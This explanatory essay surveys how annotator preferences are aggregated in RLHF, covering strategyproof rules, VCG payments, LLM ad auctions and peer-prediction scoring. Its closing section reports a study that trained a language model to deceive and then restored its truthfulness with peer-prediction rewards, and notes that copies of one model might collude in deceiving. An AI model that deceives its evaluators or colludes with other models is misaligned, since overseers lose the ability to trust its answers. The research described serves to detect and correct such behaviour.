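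A chatbot that uses the ensemble can show several responses side by side, write a statement that people in different groups could accept, pick one of the models at random for each answer, or use the model that best matches the user. Matching gives people more of what they want but may reinforce their existing views. Some decisions, such as whether to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, can't vary between users, because the people at risk may not be the ones asking. For those decisions, someone still has to combine the models into one rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) calls for public input on training objectives as well as at other stages of development.

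Where answers can vary between users, tailoring them may bring large gains. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from response X and 0 from Y, and the other half the reverse. Giving everyone the same response, or the same lottery between the two, yields an average utility of 0.5, whereas giving each group its favourite yields 1. This is easy if the groups are separate, but a user may be a student, a parent and a French speaker, and dividing people by every combination of such labels leaves too little data on each combination.

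*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) adapts Nash learning to overlapping groups. The method keeps a lottery for each group and combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to. It needs only one comparison per user, and as the data grows, it achieves the limit D within every group at once. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although small groups need more.

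They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion in the group that did worst was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. If membership is unrelated to what people want, the method can't improve on the general limit. For the Pell Grant, the chatbot would need to know, or guess, which students have low incomes.

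### When disagreement is noise

Standard training is a reasonable choice when annotators are trying to judge the same thing. If two programmers disagree about which piece of code is correct, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, so we want a method that averages out mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each annotator's utility for a response is a common average plus a random deviation, and that the deviations are independent and equally spread for every response. They prove that, apart from some unusual distributions, standard training then ranks the responses by average utility. Halpern and colleagues also say that these methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

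The result doesn't cover the Pell Grant case, because opinions about information on the grant vary far more than opinions about the alternatives. It also doesn't cover annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the model, as voters can under a Borda count.

Developers can look for signs that disagreement is more than noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They used a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and didn't give the models the instruction behind each choice. In one version of the method, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it mixed the two.

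The range of scores also helped with prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Using a cautious estimate from the low end of each range cut this to 13% in the best version, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

A poor fit is another warning sign. The model for the 100 annotators predicted that 37% would prefer A to B, but 55% did. If annotators shared one opinion and made only random mistakes, as Bradley-Terry assumes, a large dataset wouldn't show a gap that big. A good fit is much weaker evidence that people share an opinion. When 4.8% of users love response a and every comparison splits 50:50, equal scores fit the data perfectly, so a developer who asked each person only once would conclude that nobody minds which response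 the chatbot gives.

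## Feedback rules that people cannot profit from manipulating

Of the same 100 annotators, 55 rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 rank them B, C, A. Standard training puts B first, as a Borda count would. But if 36 of the 55 pretend to prefer C to B, B's Borda score falls from 0.725 to 0.545, just below A's 0.55, and their favourite, A, comes first. Annotators who care how the finished model behaves therefore have a reason to misreport. Researchers have looked for training methods that remove this reason, and have worked out what is lost by using them.

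### The mean and the median

Suppose five people are deciding how cautious a chatbot should be, and they want levels 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. If the developer uses the mean of their reports, the result is 4.6 when everyone is honest. The person who wants 9 can raise the mean to 6.8 by reporting 20, or to 9 by reporting 31.

The others can exaggerate too. On a form that accepts numbers from 0 to 10, the five end up reporting 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the mean is 4. If the form goes up to 20 and their wishes stay the same, they end up reporting 0, 0, 0, 15 and 20, and the mean is 7.

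The median, or middle report, is 4 whether the last person reports 9 or 20. That person could change it only by reporting less than 4, which would lower it, further from what they want. The people who want 1 and 2 could only raise it, which would also make it worse for them, and the person who wants 4 already has it. The median is therefore strategyproof, as long as each person has one favourite level and likes other levels less as those levels move away from it in either direction.

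The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If everyone loses 1 for each step away from their favourite level, level 4 gives the lowest total loss, 13. But if the person who wants 9 loses 10 per step, the total is 58 at level 4 and only 22 at level 9. The median can't take this into account, because if people could report how strongly they feel, they could also exaggerate.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

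The median works because the options lie on a line. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no comparable rule exists when people can rank the options in any order. Suppose a strategyproof voting rule picks a single winner for every combination of rankings, and at least three alternatives can each win under some combination. Then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the alternatives that can win.

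With only two alternatives, the theorem doesn't apply, and a majority vote is strategyproof. Gibbard later showed that a rule involving chance can also be strategyproof, but only if it is a random mixture of simple rules, each of which either responds to a single voter or chooses between two fixed alternatives.

### What one annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to RLHF. In its model, an annotator's utility from a response is a weighted sum of the response's features. Annotators can't choose which responses they compare, but they can answer as if they had different weights. The developer wants the highest average utility.

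One existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates the weight each annotator gives to each feature of a response and maximises total utility. Suppose one annotator values only detail and another values only warmth, each with a weight of 1. A balanced response has half a unit of each feature, and a dry one has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. The balanced response wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to give warmth a weight of −1, the balanced response's apparent total drops to 0.5 and the dry one wins. The first annotator's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

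MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator, can be manipulated with the same lie. If the second annotator now gives each feature a weight of 0.5, the balanced response is worth 0.5 to both annotators, so the method chooses it. But if the first annotator claims to dislike warmth, the balanced response appears to be worth nothing to them, and the method switches to the dry response.

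A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose weights can be as high as 1, and ten annotators each put a weight of 0.1 on accuracy. One response has 10 units of accuracy, so it is worth 10. Another has no accuracy, 0.01 units of humour and 10.1 units of length, which nobody cares about. An eleventh annotator, who cares only about humour, claims to care only about length. The long response now appears to be worth 10.1, so it wins, and total welfare falls from 10 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost as large as the model allows. The example depends on ten people having mild preferences and on a scale that leaves the eleventh plenty of room to exaggerate.

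### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, however much data it has.

The proof turns an RLHF problem into an election. Suppose there are ten annotators. The first gets a utility of 1 from response A and almost 1 from response B, while the other nine get almost 0 from A and 1 from B. If the first annotator is the dictator, the method picks A, which gives a total utility of about 1, although B would give almost 10.

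Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten share a second choice worth almost 1 to each of them. The lottery always picks somebody's favourite, which gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost 10. If many responses could be the shared second choice, a rule that chooses between two fixed responses will usually miss it too.

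The best achievable welfare isn't always the fair comparison, though, because a method that would find the shared second choice from honest reports may miss it when people lie, as the example with accuracy and length shows.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming more about what the model can do. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first finds the weights that best explain each annotator's answers (the maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs) and a range of other weights consistent with those answers. It then takes the annotators' median weight on each feature and chooses the model that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in the range.

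Suppose a third annotator, who gives detail and warmth weights of 0.5 each, joins the one who values only detail and the one who values only warmth. The lie about warmth still works on a method that adds up utilities. But the median weights are 0.5 and 0.5 with or without the lie, so a method that uses them picks the balanced response.

This protection can fail if the model has to choose between just those two responses. Suppose the weights on detail and warmth are 1 and 0.4 for Ana, 0.6 and 1 for Boris, and 0.7 and 0.1 for Chloe. With the median weights, 0.7 and 0.4, the balanced response scores 0.55 and the dry one 0.525, so the balanced response wins. Ana slightly prefers the dry one. If she reports a weight of 0 on warmth, the median weight on warmth drops to 0.1, and the dry response wins.

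The algorithm therefore assumes that a model can provide any amount of one feature, within limits, regardless of how much it provides of the others. In that case Ana wants as much detail and as much warmth as possible. The median weights on both are positive, so she gets both by reporting honestly. The assumption is strong, because a chatbot can't add much detail to its answers and also keep them brief.

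Even then, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate people's weights from noisy answers. An error can make a median positive when it should be negative, and a lie might happen to correct it. With high probability, the most that an annotator can gain by lying is

constant × κ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain. The number κ is small only if the annotator's comparisons are informative about every model that training could produce, since a lie might lead to any of them.

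The algorithm's shortfall from the best average welfare has two parts, which grow roughly with √(d/k) and k·√(d/n). More annotators reduce the first part but increase the second. To double the number of annotators without increasing the second part, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

Adding annotators brings the median close to the average only if people's weights are spread fairly evenly around that average. In a case like the Pell Grant, 90 students might put a weight of −0.1 on information about the grant, and 10 might put a weight of 5 on it. The average is 0.41, so the information should stay in. The median is −0.1, and it would stay −0.1 even if the developer asked a million students divided in the same way.

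### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues approach the problem through what a model does for people once it is in use. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, each query is a choice between two responses. Let α be the list of differences between their features, and p the probability that the model picks the first response. The model's impact vector is

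ψ = average over queries of α · (p − 1/2).

The impact vector measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. Suppose accepting adds 2 units of detail and removes 1 unit of warmth on half the queries, and adds 2 units of warmth on the other half. A model that always accepts has an impact of 0.5 on detail and 0.25 on warmth. Someone with weights of 1 and 0.5 on these features gains 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Two models with the same impact vector are equally good for everyone, even if their parameters differ.

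This makes it possible to hold a separate vote on each query. People say only which response they prefer, and more votes for a response never make the model less likely to give it. A person's total welfare is the sum of their welfare from each query, and each vote affects only one query, so they do best by voting honestly. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because each vote is between two options and people's preferences over whole models must be additive in this way.

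Random dictatorship is a special case, in which the system answers each query as a randomly chosen person would. If 60% of people prefer the first response, the system gives that response 60% of the time. No one gains by lying, because a person's stated preference matters only when the system draws that person, and then it decides the response.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the system doesn't need a separate model for each person, because welfare depends only on the average impact. A single model can produce the average of the impact vectors that suit different people best, or come as close to it as the developer likes. With one query and a 60:40 split, that model scores the preferred response 0.405 higher, so it picks that response 60% of the time. With many queries, the model may not match the split on each one, but it matches the lottery's average effect on every feature, and so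 on every person.

In the worst case, the loss of welfare has no limit. Suppose Ana gains 3 from the first response and Boris loses 1. Always giving that response produces a total of 1 more than a coin flip between the two responses. A lottery between Ana and Boris is equivalent to that coin flip, so it gains nothing over it.

This looks so bad partly because the scale starts at the score for a coin flip. If it started at the score for always giving the worse response, a lottery with equal weights would achieve at least 1/k of the maximum, because at least one person must prefer the response with the higher total. That is the same fraction as in the limit Kleine Buening and colleagues found.

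### Losses and harm in real data

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to estimate the loss. The largest group they describe is 2,387 annotators who compared language-model responses, from a dataset covering five countries. The smallest is 19 people involved with a food charity, who chose between possible recipients of donations. The other two datasets cover the allocation of kidneys and the "trolley problems" of the Moral Machine project, in which people choose which group of characters to save.

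| Choices about | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare gain lost under random dictatorship | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

Random dictatorship loses more when people are more evenly divided. These losses are far below the worst case, but a quarter of the possible gain is a lot to lose if few annotators would have lied. The final column shows how well the weighted sums predict choices that the researchers held back. For the trolley problems, the sums predict little better than chance, so the loss there is only a rough estimate.

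The annotators of language-model responses also fared very differently from one another. Standard training, random dictatorship and even the model with the highest total welfare each left some of them worse off than a coin flip would. A developer can address this by maximising total welfare subject to a welfare floor for each person. A floor of zero is always possible, because a model that flips coins gives everyone exactly zero. In effect, the floor raises the welfare weights of the people who would otherwise fall below it.

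In this dataset, the floors removed the worst harms, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of annotators with unusual preferences, and everyone else would gain if the developer dropped those annotators from the data. People can also gain from a floor by claiming to be harmed. MaxMin-RLHF aims for the highest floor that everyone can reach, and the annotator in the earlier example manipulated it this way.

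### Why one proof finds manipulation and another finds none

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that standard RLHF, which pools everyone's answers, is strategyproof in a limiting case. Their assumptions differ from those of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose result seems to contradict theirs.

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues, limiting case |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Weighted sums of features | Weighted sums of features |
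| Honest answers | More mixed when the choice is close | Always the preferred response |
| What training estimates | Each person's weights, including their strength | One set of weights for everybody |
| Finished model | Maximises estimated welfare | Chooses at random, using the fitted probabilities |
| Aim | The highest average welfare | Truthful answers, even at a cost in welfare |

Whether annotators can manipulate standard training depends most on what is assumed about their honest answers. Suppose an annotator slightly prefers one response and would honestly pick it 60% of the time. By acting as if the preference were twice as strong, the annotator picks it 69% of the time and moves the model further in that direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that more exaggeration always helps the annotator, so standard training is manipulable whenever honest answers are noisy. In the limiting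 case where honest annotators always pick the response they prefer, they cannot exaggerate and can lie only by picking a response they like less.

Much of this "lying" would be hard to recognise because it consists of answering more consistently than one's real feelings justify, which a supervisor could easily mistake for careful work. The problem shrinks quickly as people's preferences become more decisive.

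The limiting result also requires the finished model to keep choosing at random. With the 100 annotators, a model that compares pairs of responses using the fitted probabilities gives nobody a reason to lie. If further training makes the model give the highest-scoring response almost every time, the 36 liars get what they want. Developers often train models this way, so the result probably applies to few finished chatbots. The result is consistent with the 1/k limit, because random dictatorship is strategyproof and can do very badly.

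### Steering a model with honest answers

Even under a strategyproof rule, the person who assigns the work can influence the result. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tends to call health answers unsafe, and Bob, who tends to call political answers unsafe. If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, the model learns that few answers are unsafe. Swapping their tasks has the opposite effect, even though both remain honest and do the same amount of work.

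Liu and colleagues tested this on existing safety ratings by 104 people. The training data included three ratings from each person and three for each response, with a fixed gender balance for each response. Assigning people to responses based on their past answers raised the share of new responses that the trained model classified as unsafe from 16% to 72% in one split of the data, but only from 0% to 5% in another. In a separate task, rating hazards in road videos, they could raise or lower a model's scores by about 3.5 points out of 100. Making some assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings narrowed the gap between the raised and lowered scores.

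The same weakness affects voting on each query, because whoever assigns the annotators decides who votes on what.

### Do people manipulate feedback?

Much of the theory assumes that people will manipulate their feedback when they can profit from it. For example, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) sets out to design a method for selfish workers who may misreport to gain influence or payment. The experimental evidence for this assumption is more mixed.

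People adjust their feedback when it affects what they will get. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 people a music player. Those told that it learned their tastes mainly from likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half the participants said they adjusted their feedback in real life too, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. But these listeners were mostly trying to help a system learn their own tastes, whereas an annotator who exaggerates is trying to outweigh other people.

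*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studies a situation closer to the annotator's. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split money and the other accepts or rejects. People who knew their answers would train an AI system changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit themselves. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

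That is deliberate influence, but it isn't the selfish calculation that the models assume. In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), participants rejected unfair offers even though they could have earned more by training the system to accept them. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a sign of intuition rather than careful planning. A strategyproof rule removes the selfish reason to misreport, but it may do little about people who want to teach a model what is right.

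Voting experiments suggest that people manipulate a rule when they can see how to. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran Borda elections in a laboratory and found surprisingly little manipulation, even by people who knew the other voters' preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when they also knew the others' actual votes. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, compared ways of dividing a budget between projects. When the budget was set by the mean of the votes and the best strategy was easy to identify, people cast the extreme votes that theory predicts. The results for a version of the median were mixed.

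An annotator comparing two chatbot answers can't see the other annotators' votes and would struggle to work out how one more comparison changes the model, so manipulation by isolated individuals is probably rare. An organised group with a shared aim seems a more serious threat. None of these experiments involved the paid annotators who help train commercial chatbots. Many of them may not care how the model turns out, and although a strategyproof rule gives them no reason to lie, it doesn't motivate them to read the answers carefully.

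## Paying for truthful reports

Most strategyproof rules without payments lose welfare because they ignore how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Payments can let a rule take this into account. If participants have to pay when their reports change the outcome in a way that makes others worse off, exaggerating can cost them money.

Suppose a hospital, a clinic and a charity must choose one of two versions of a language model, A or B, to share. A is worth €5,000 to the hospital and nothing to the other two, while B is worth €3,000 to the clinic, €1,000 to the charity and nothing to the hospital. A majority vote is strategyproof here, but it picks B, worth €4,000 in total, over A, worth €5,000. The developer could instead ask all three how much each version is worth to them and pick the one with the higher total, but then the clinic would have an incentive to claim that B was worth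 €10,000 to it.

### Charging for the loss to others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism solves this problem. It combines ideas that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves published separately between 1961 and 1973, by Novikov's dating. It picks the option with the highest reported total and charges each participant the loss that its presence causes the others. If x* is the chosen option, participant i pays

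pᵢ = max over x of Σ vⱼ(x) − Σ vⱼ(x*),

where vⱼ(x) is the value that participant j reports for option x, and both sums leave out participant i.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Others' total if it were absent | Others' total now | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5 | 0 | 4 (B wins) | 0 | 4 |
| Clinic | 0 | 3 | 5 (A wins) | 5 | 0 |
| Charity | 0 | 1 | 5 (A wins) | 5 | 0 |

A wins by 5 to 4, and the hospital gains 5 − 4 = 1 after its payment. Overstating its value would change nothing, because its payment depends only on what the others report. If it reported less than 4, B would win and it would gain nothing. The clinic could make B win by reporting more than 4, but it would then pay 4 for something worth 3 to it. The charity would have to report more than 2, and would pay 2 for something worth 1 to it. Neither the clinic nor the charity would gain by understating its value,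 since A would still win.

The same reasoning covers any number of participants and options. After paying, a participant is left with its own value for the chosen option plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that its report can't affect. It therefore does best when the mechanism picks the option with the highest sum of its true value and the others' reported values, and reporting truthfully makes the mechanism pick that option. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that participants could rank the outcomes in any order, whereas outcomes here include payments and everyone prefers to pay less.

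When a single item is for sale, VCG becomes the second-price auction. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is what the runner-up loses by not getting the item.

### Collusion and missing money

VCG protects only against participants who lie alone. If the clinic and the charity both report that B is worth 6 to them, B wins by 12 to 5. Without the clinic, B would still win by 6 to 5, so the clinic pays nothing, and the same is true of the charity. They get the version they want, and the true total value falls from 5 to 4. The clinic could do this without a partner if it could register twice under different names.

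The simplest safe course is for the developer to keep the hospital's payment of 4. Giving it to the clinic and the charity seems fair, since they are stuck with the version they didn't want. But if they split it equally, the clinic can gain by reporting 3.9 instead of 3, which raises the hospital's payment to 4.9 and the clinic's share from 2 to 2.45.

Sometimes the payments raise too little money. If all three preferred A, none of them would change the outcome, so none would pay, but the developer would still have to cover the cost of training. In the piano sale, where the piano is worth 0.3 to Erika and 0.5 to Peter, Peter would pay 0.3 under VCG and Erika would receive 0.5. Someone outside the sale would have to supply the other 0.2.

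### Fine-tuning one model for several groups

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG to a company that trains one model for several groups, such as departments of a firm. Each group reports its size wᵢ and a reward model. The company then looks for the model θ that maximises

Σ wᵢ · vᵢ(θ) − D(θ),

where vᵢ(θ) is the average score that group i's reward model gives to θ's responses, and D is the usual penalty for straying from the starting model.

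Suppose two departments of equal size are training a model that starts out giving a cautious answer half the time and a lively one the other half. The legal department values the cautious answer at 1 and the lively one at 0.5, and the sales department has the opposite values. If both report honestly, their preferences cancel out, so the model doesn't change and each department gets an average value of 0.75. If the legal department instead claims that the lively answer is worth 0 to it, the trained model is cautious 88% of the time and the department gets 0.94, assuming a penalty of 0.25 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model has moved. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group can always gain from a lie of this kind if it prefers some responses to others but puts a positive value on all of them.

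Their payment rule is VCG with the penalty D counted as part of the other groups' total. The legal department would pay 0.11 if it were honest and 0.38 if it lied, which would leave it with 0.64 for honesty and 0.56 for lying. For common penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best policy differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report can't affect. The rule works because the objective is a sum, so it doesn't extend to developers who want to maximise the product or the minimum of the groups' values.

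Calculating the payments takes a lot of compute because the developer has to retrain the model without each group to find out what that group owes. Ten groups require ten extra training runs. The developer could instead reuse models saved partway through the main run, which takes almost no extra compute but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the developer may end up owing a group money.

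Sun and colleagues tested the rule on the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2. In one test, a group that wanted harmless answers shared the model with a group that wanted funny ones. In the other, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. A group could exaggerate its size or report a more extreme reward model. Both lies raised a group's utility when there were no payments, but with payments honesty gave the highest utility in every case. The groups were simulated with reward models, so we still don't know how real organisations would behave.

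### Auctions for each token

Advertisers might also pay to influence a text while a model is writing it. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues propose an auction for every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model adds at each step. Each advertiser has its own language model, which gives its preferred probabilities pᵢ for the next token, and makes a bid bᵢ. The auction can draw the token from the weighted average

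q = (b₁p₁ + … + bₙpₙ) / (b₁ + … + bₙ).

Dütting and colleagues require the rule to be monotone, meaning that raising a bid never moves the probabilities away from what the advertiser wants. The weighted average meets this condition. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities doesn't, though it also has a basis in how developers train models. In one of their examples, two advertisers both want a token to appear half the time, but when their bids are equal, the logarithmic rule produces it five-ninths of the time.

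Any monotone rule allows a version of second-price payments. Suppose an airline always wants the next token to be "Alpha", a resort always wants "Beta", and they bid 3 and 1. If the rule makes each token's probability proportional to its bid, "Alpha" has a probability of 75%. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "Beta" if the probability of "Beta" is above that number and "Alpha" otherwise. If "Alpha" appears, the airline pays the lowest bid that would have produced it with the same random number. If the number is 0.5, a bid of 1 would have been enough, so the airline pays 1. If the number is 0.2, it would have needed to bid 4, so "Beta" appears and the airline pays nothing. On average, the airline pays about 0.64 per token.

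This guarantee is weaker than VCG's. Dütting and colleagues don't put a numerical value on any text, so they can't promise the highest total value. They also assume that the auction has access to the advertisers' real language models, because they think it implausible that anyone could gain by misreporting one.

They demonstrated the auction with a version of Google's Bard and invented brands. As Alpha Airlines' share of the bids fell from 100% to zero, the text changed from advertising only the airline, to advertising a flight and a hotel together, to advertising only Beta Resort. When the bidders were two rival hotels, Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel, the weighted average sometimes combined their names into a "Gamma Resort" that didn't exist. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) criticises token-by-token bidding for needing too much communication, and prefers bids on the finished output.

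Advertisers usually care about the whole answer, so one might wait until the text turned in its favour and then start misreporting. *Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) designs an auction in which truthful reporting is an advertiser's best strategy at every step. A single advertiser wins the placement, and the objective penalises departures from the answer the model would have given without advertising. In simulations, the auction produced more revenue and welfare than the alternatives tested, while maintaining answer quality. The simulations used a model's predictions of what each placement was worth, so they did not test whether real advertisers could game the auction.

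Other designs work with larger pieces of text. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) holds auctions for whole sentences and measures how much the advertisements change an answer from its ad-free version. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the language model to take bids into account and outlines how a company could deploy it.

### The auction that ChatGPT uses

Auctions already bring in money for chatbots, but they sell something simpler. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" for advertisements below the chatbot's answers. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising doesn't influence the answers. By the end of August 2026, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

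OpenAI has also begun to test placements that show several advertisers at once, again with second-price payments, as MarTech reports in *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. The case for honest bidding is weaker here, at least if each advertiser pays the bid of the one below. For example, suppose the top position gets 10 clicks and the second gets 9, and three advertisers value a click at 5, 4 and 1. If all three bid honestly, the first advertiser pays 4 per click and gains 10 × (5 − 4) = 10. If it bids 3 instead, it drops to second place, pays 1 per click and gains 9 × (5 − 1) = 36. VCG would charge it 13 in total for the top position and 9 for the second. It would then gain 37 at the top and 36 in second place, so it would have no reason to underbid.

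In November 2026, ChatGPT's advertising system began replacing maximum bids with targets for average cost (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets*). Vickrey's argument applies to a bid for one item, so it doesn't establish whether an advertiser should report an honest target for the average cost of many.

### Who can afford to bid

Like cost-benefit analysis, VCG measures how much an outcome matters to people by what they would pay for it. A wins by 5 to 4, but the hospital may be willing to pay more only because it has more money than the clinic and the charity. If an extra euro for each of them has more than 1.25 times the welfare weight of an extra euro for the hospital, B is the better choice, but VCG still picks A.

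A developer who knows this can build the weights into the mechanism. With a weight of 1.5 for the clinic and the charity, B wins by 6 to 5. The clinic then pays about 2.33 and the charity 0.33, and reporting truthfully is still each participant's best strategy as long as nobody can influence their own weight. But the developer has to find out who is poor, and participants have a reason to claim that they are.

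Dütting and colleagues contrast their token auction, where bids determine each bidder's weight, with payment-free methods for combining budget proposals, which give everyone equal weight. Weighting by bids seems acceptable for an advertisement, where the advertisers are buying space. It would be much harder to defend for a chatbot's answers about politics or medicine, because people with little money would have little influence over answers that affect them just as much.

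### Judgements that nobody can check

Developers also pay people for their opinions, for example on whether an answer is misleading. When the payer later learns the truth, as with a weather forecast, a suitable scoring rule ensures that people earn the most on average by reporting their honest probabilities. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) points out that such rules can't be used when the payer never observes the truth.

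Peer prediction compares people's answers with one another instead. The payment depends on how well one annotator's answer predicts another's. In the original version, the payer has to know what annotators expect of one another before they answer. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this requirement by asking a second question. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, each person gives their own answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Someone who gives answer k then scores

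log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σ x̄ⱼ · log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric average of people's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is this person's prediction for answer j. The first term, the information score, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The sum, the prediction score, rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose many annotators judge whether a chatbot's answer is misleading. They know from experience that half of the chatbot's answers mislead 60% of people and the other half mislead 20%. An annotator who finds the answer misleading infers a 75% chance that it is the more misleading kind, and predicts that 50% of annotators will call it misleading. An annotator who doesn't find it misleading predicts 33%. In fact, 60% call it misleading.

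| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 60% | 40% |
| Predicted share of yes | 50% | 33% |
| Information score | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.32 | −0.49 |

The annotators don't know this result when they answer. For someone who finds the answer misleading, saying yes earns an information score of 0.34 if 60% agree and −0.59 if only 20% do. That averages 0.11, compared with −0.19 for saying no. For someone who doesn't find it misleading, saying no averages 0.05 and saying yes −0.28. The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's, so they expect it to be more common than the average prediction. Paying annotators to match a random colleague would give someone who finds the answer misleading no reason to say so, because they expect only half the others to agree and would earn as much by saying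 no.

*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) used truth-serum bonuses to pay participants in an experiment on algorithmic fairness. Its appendix says that people get a high information score when their answer is rarer than predicted, which is backwards. The mistake is easy to make, and people who can't follow the formula have to trust that honest answers earn more.

### When everyone gives the same answer

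Honest reporting is an equilibrium of the truth serum, but there are others. If all the annotators say yes without reading anything, and predict that 100% will say yes, each of them scores 0. When annotators report honestly, the gains of those who say yes cancel the losses of those who say no, so they also average 0 and do more work for the same total pay.

The developer can make honesty pay better by giving the prediction score less weight. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates Prelec's result that the information score is highest on average when everyone is honest. With half the weight on predictions, the honest annotators in the example would average about 0.04 each. But the scores would no longer cancel out, so the developer would have to fund the difference.

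Even then, a group that agreed to give the opposite of its honest answers would earn as much as an honest group, as Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) note in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. Other payment rules can have equilibria that pay more than honesty, a problem that designers of crowd-worker payments have had to deal with, according to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018).

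### Scoring AI systems against one another

The same methods can score AI systems when nobody has the correct answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) rewards a model's answer according to how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer. If seeing the first answer raises the probability the expert gives the second from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69.

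Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then used peer-prediction rewards to make it truthful again. The training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In separate tests, such judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. But the theorems cover only models that deceive independently. Copies of one model could easily share the same deceptive habits, so collusion may be a more serious problem among AI models than among human annotators.

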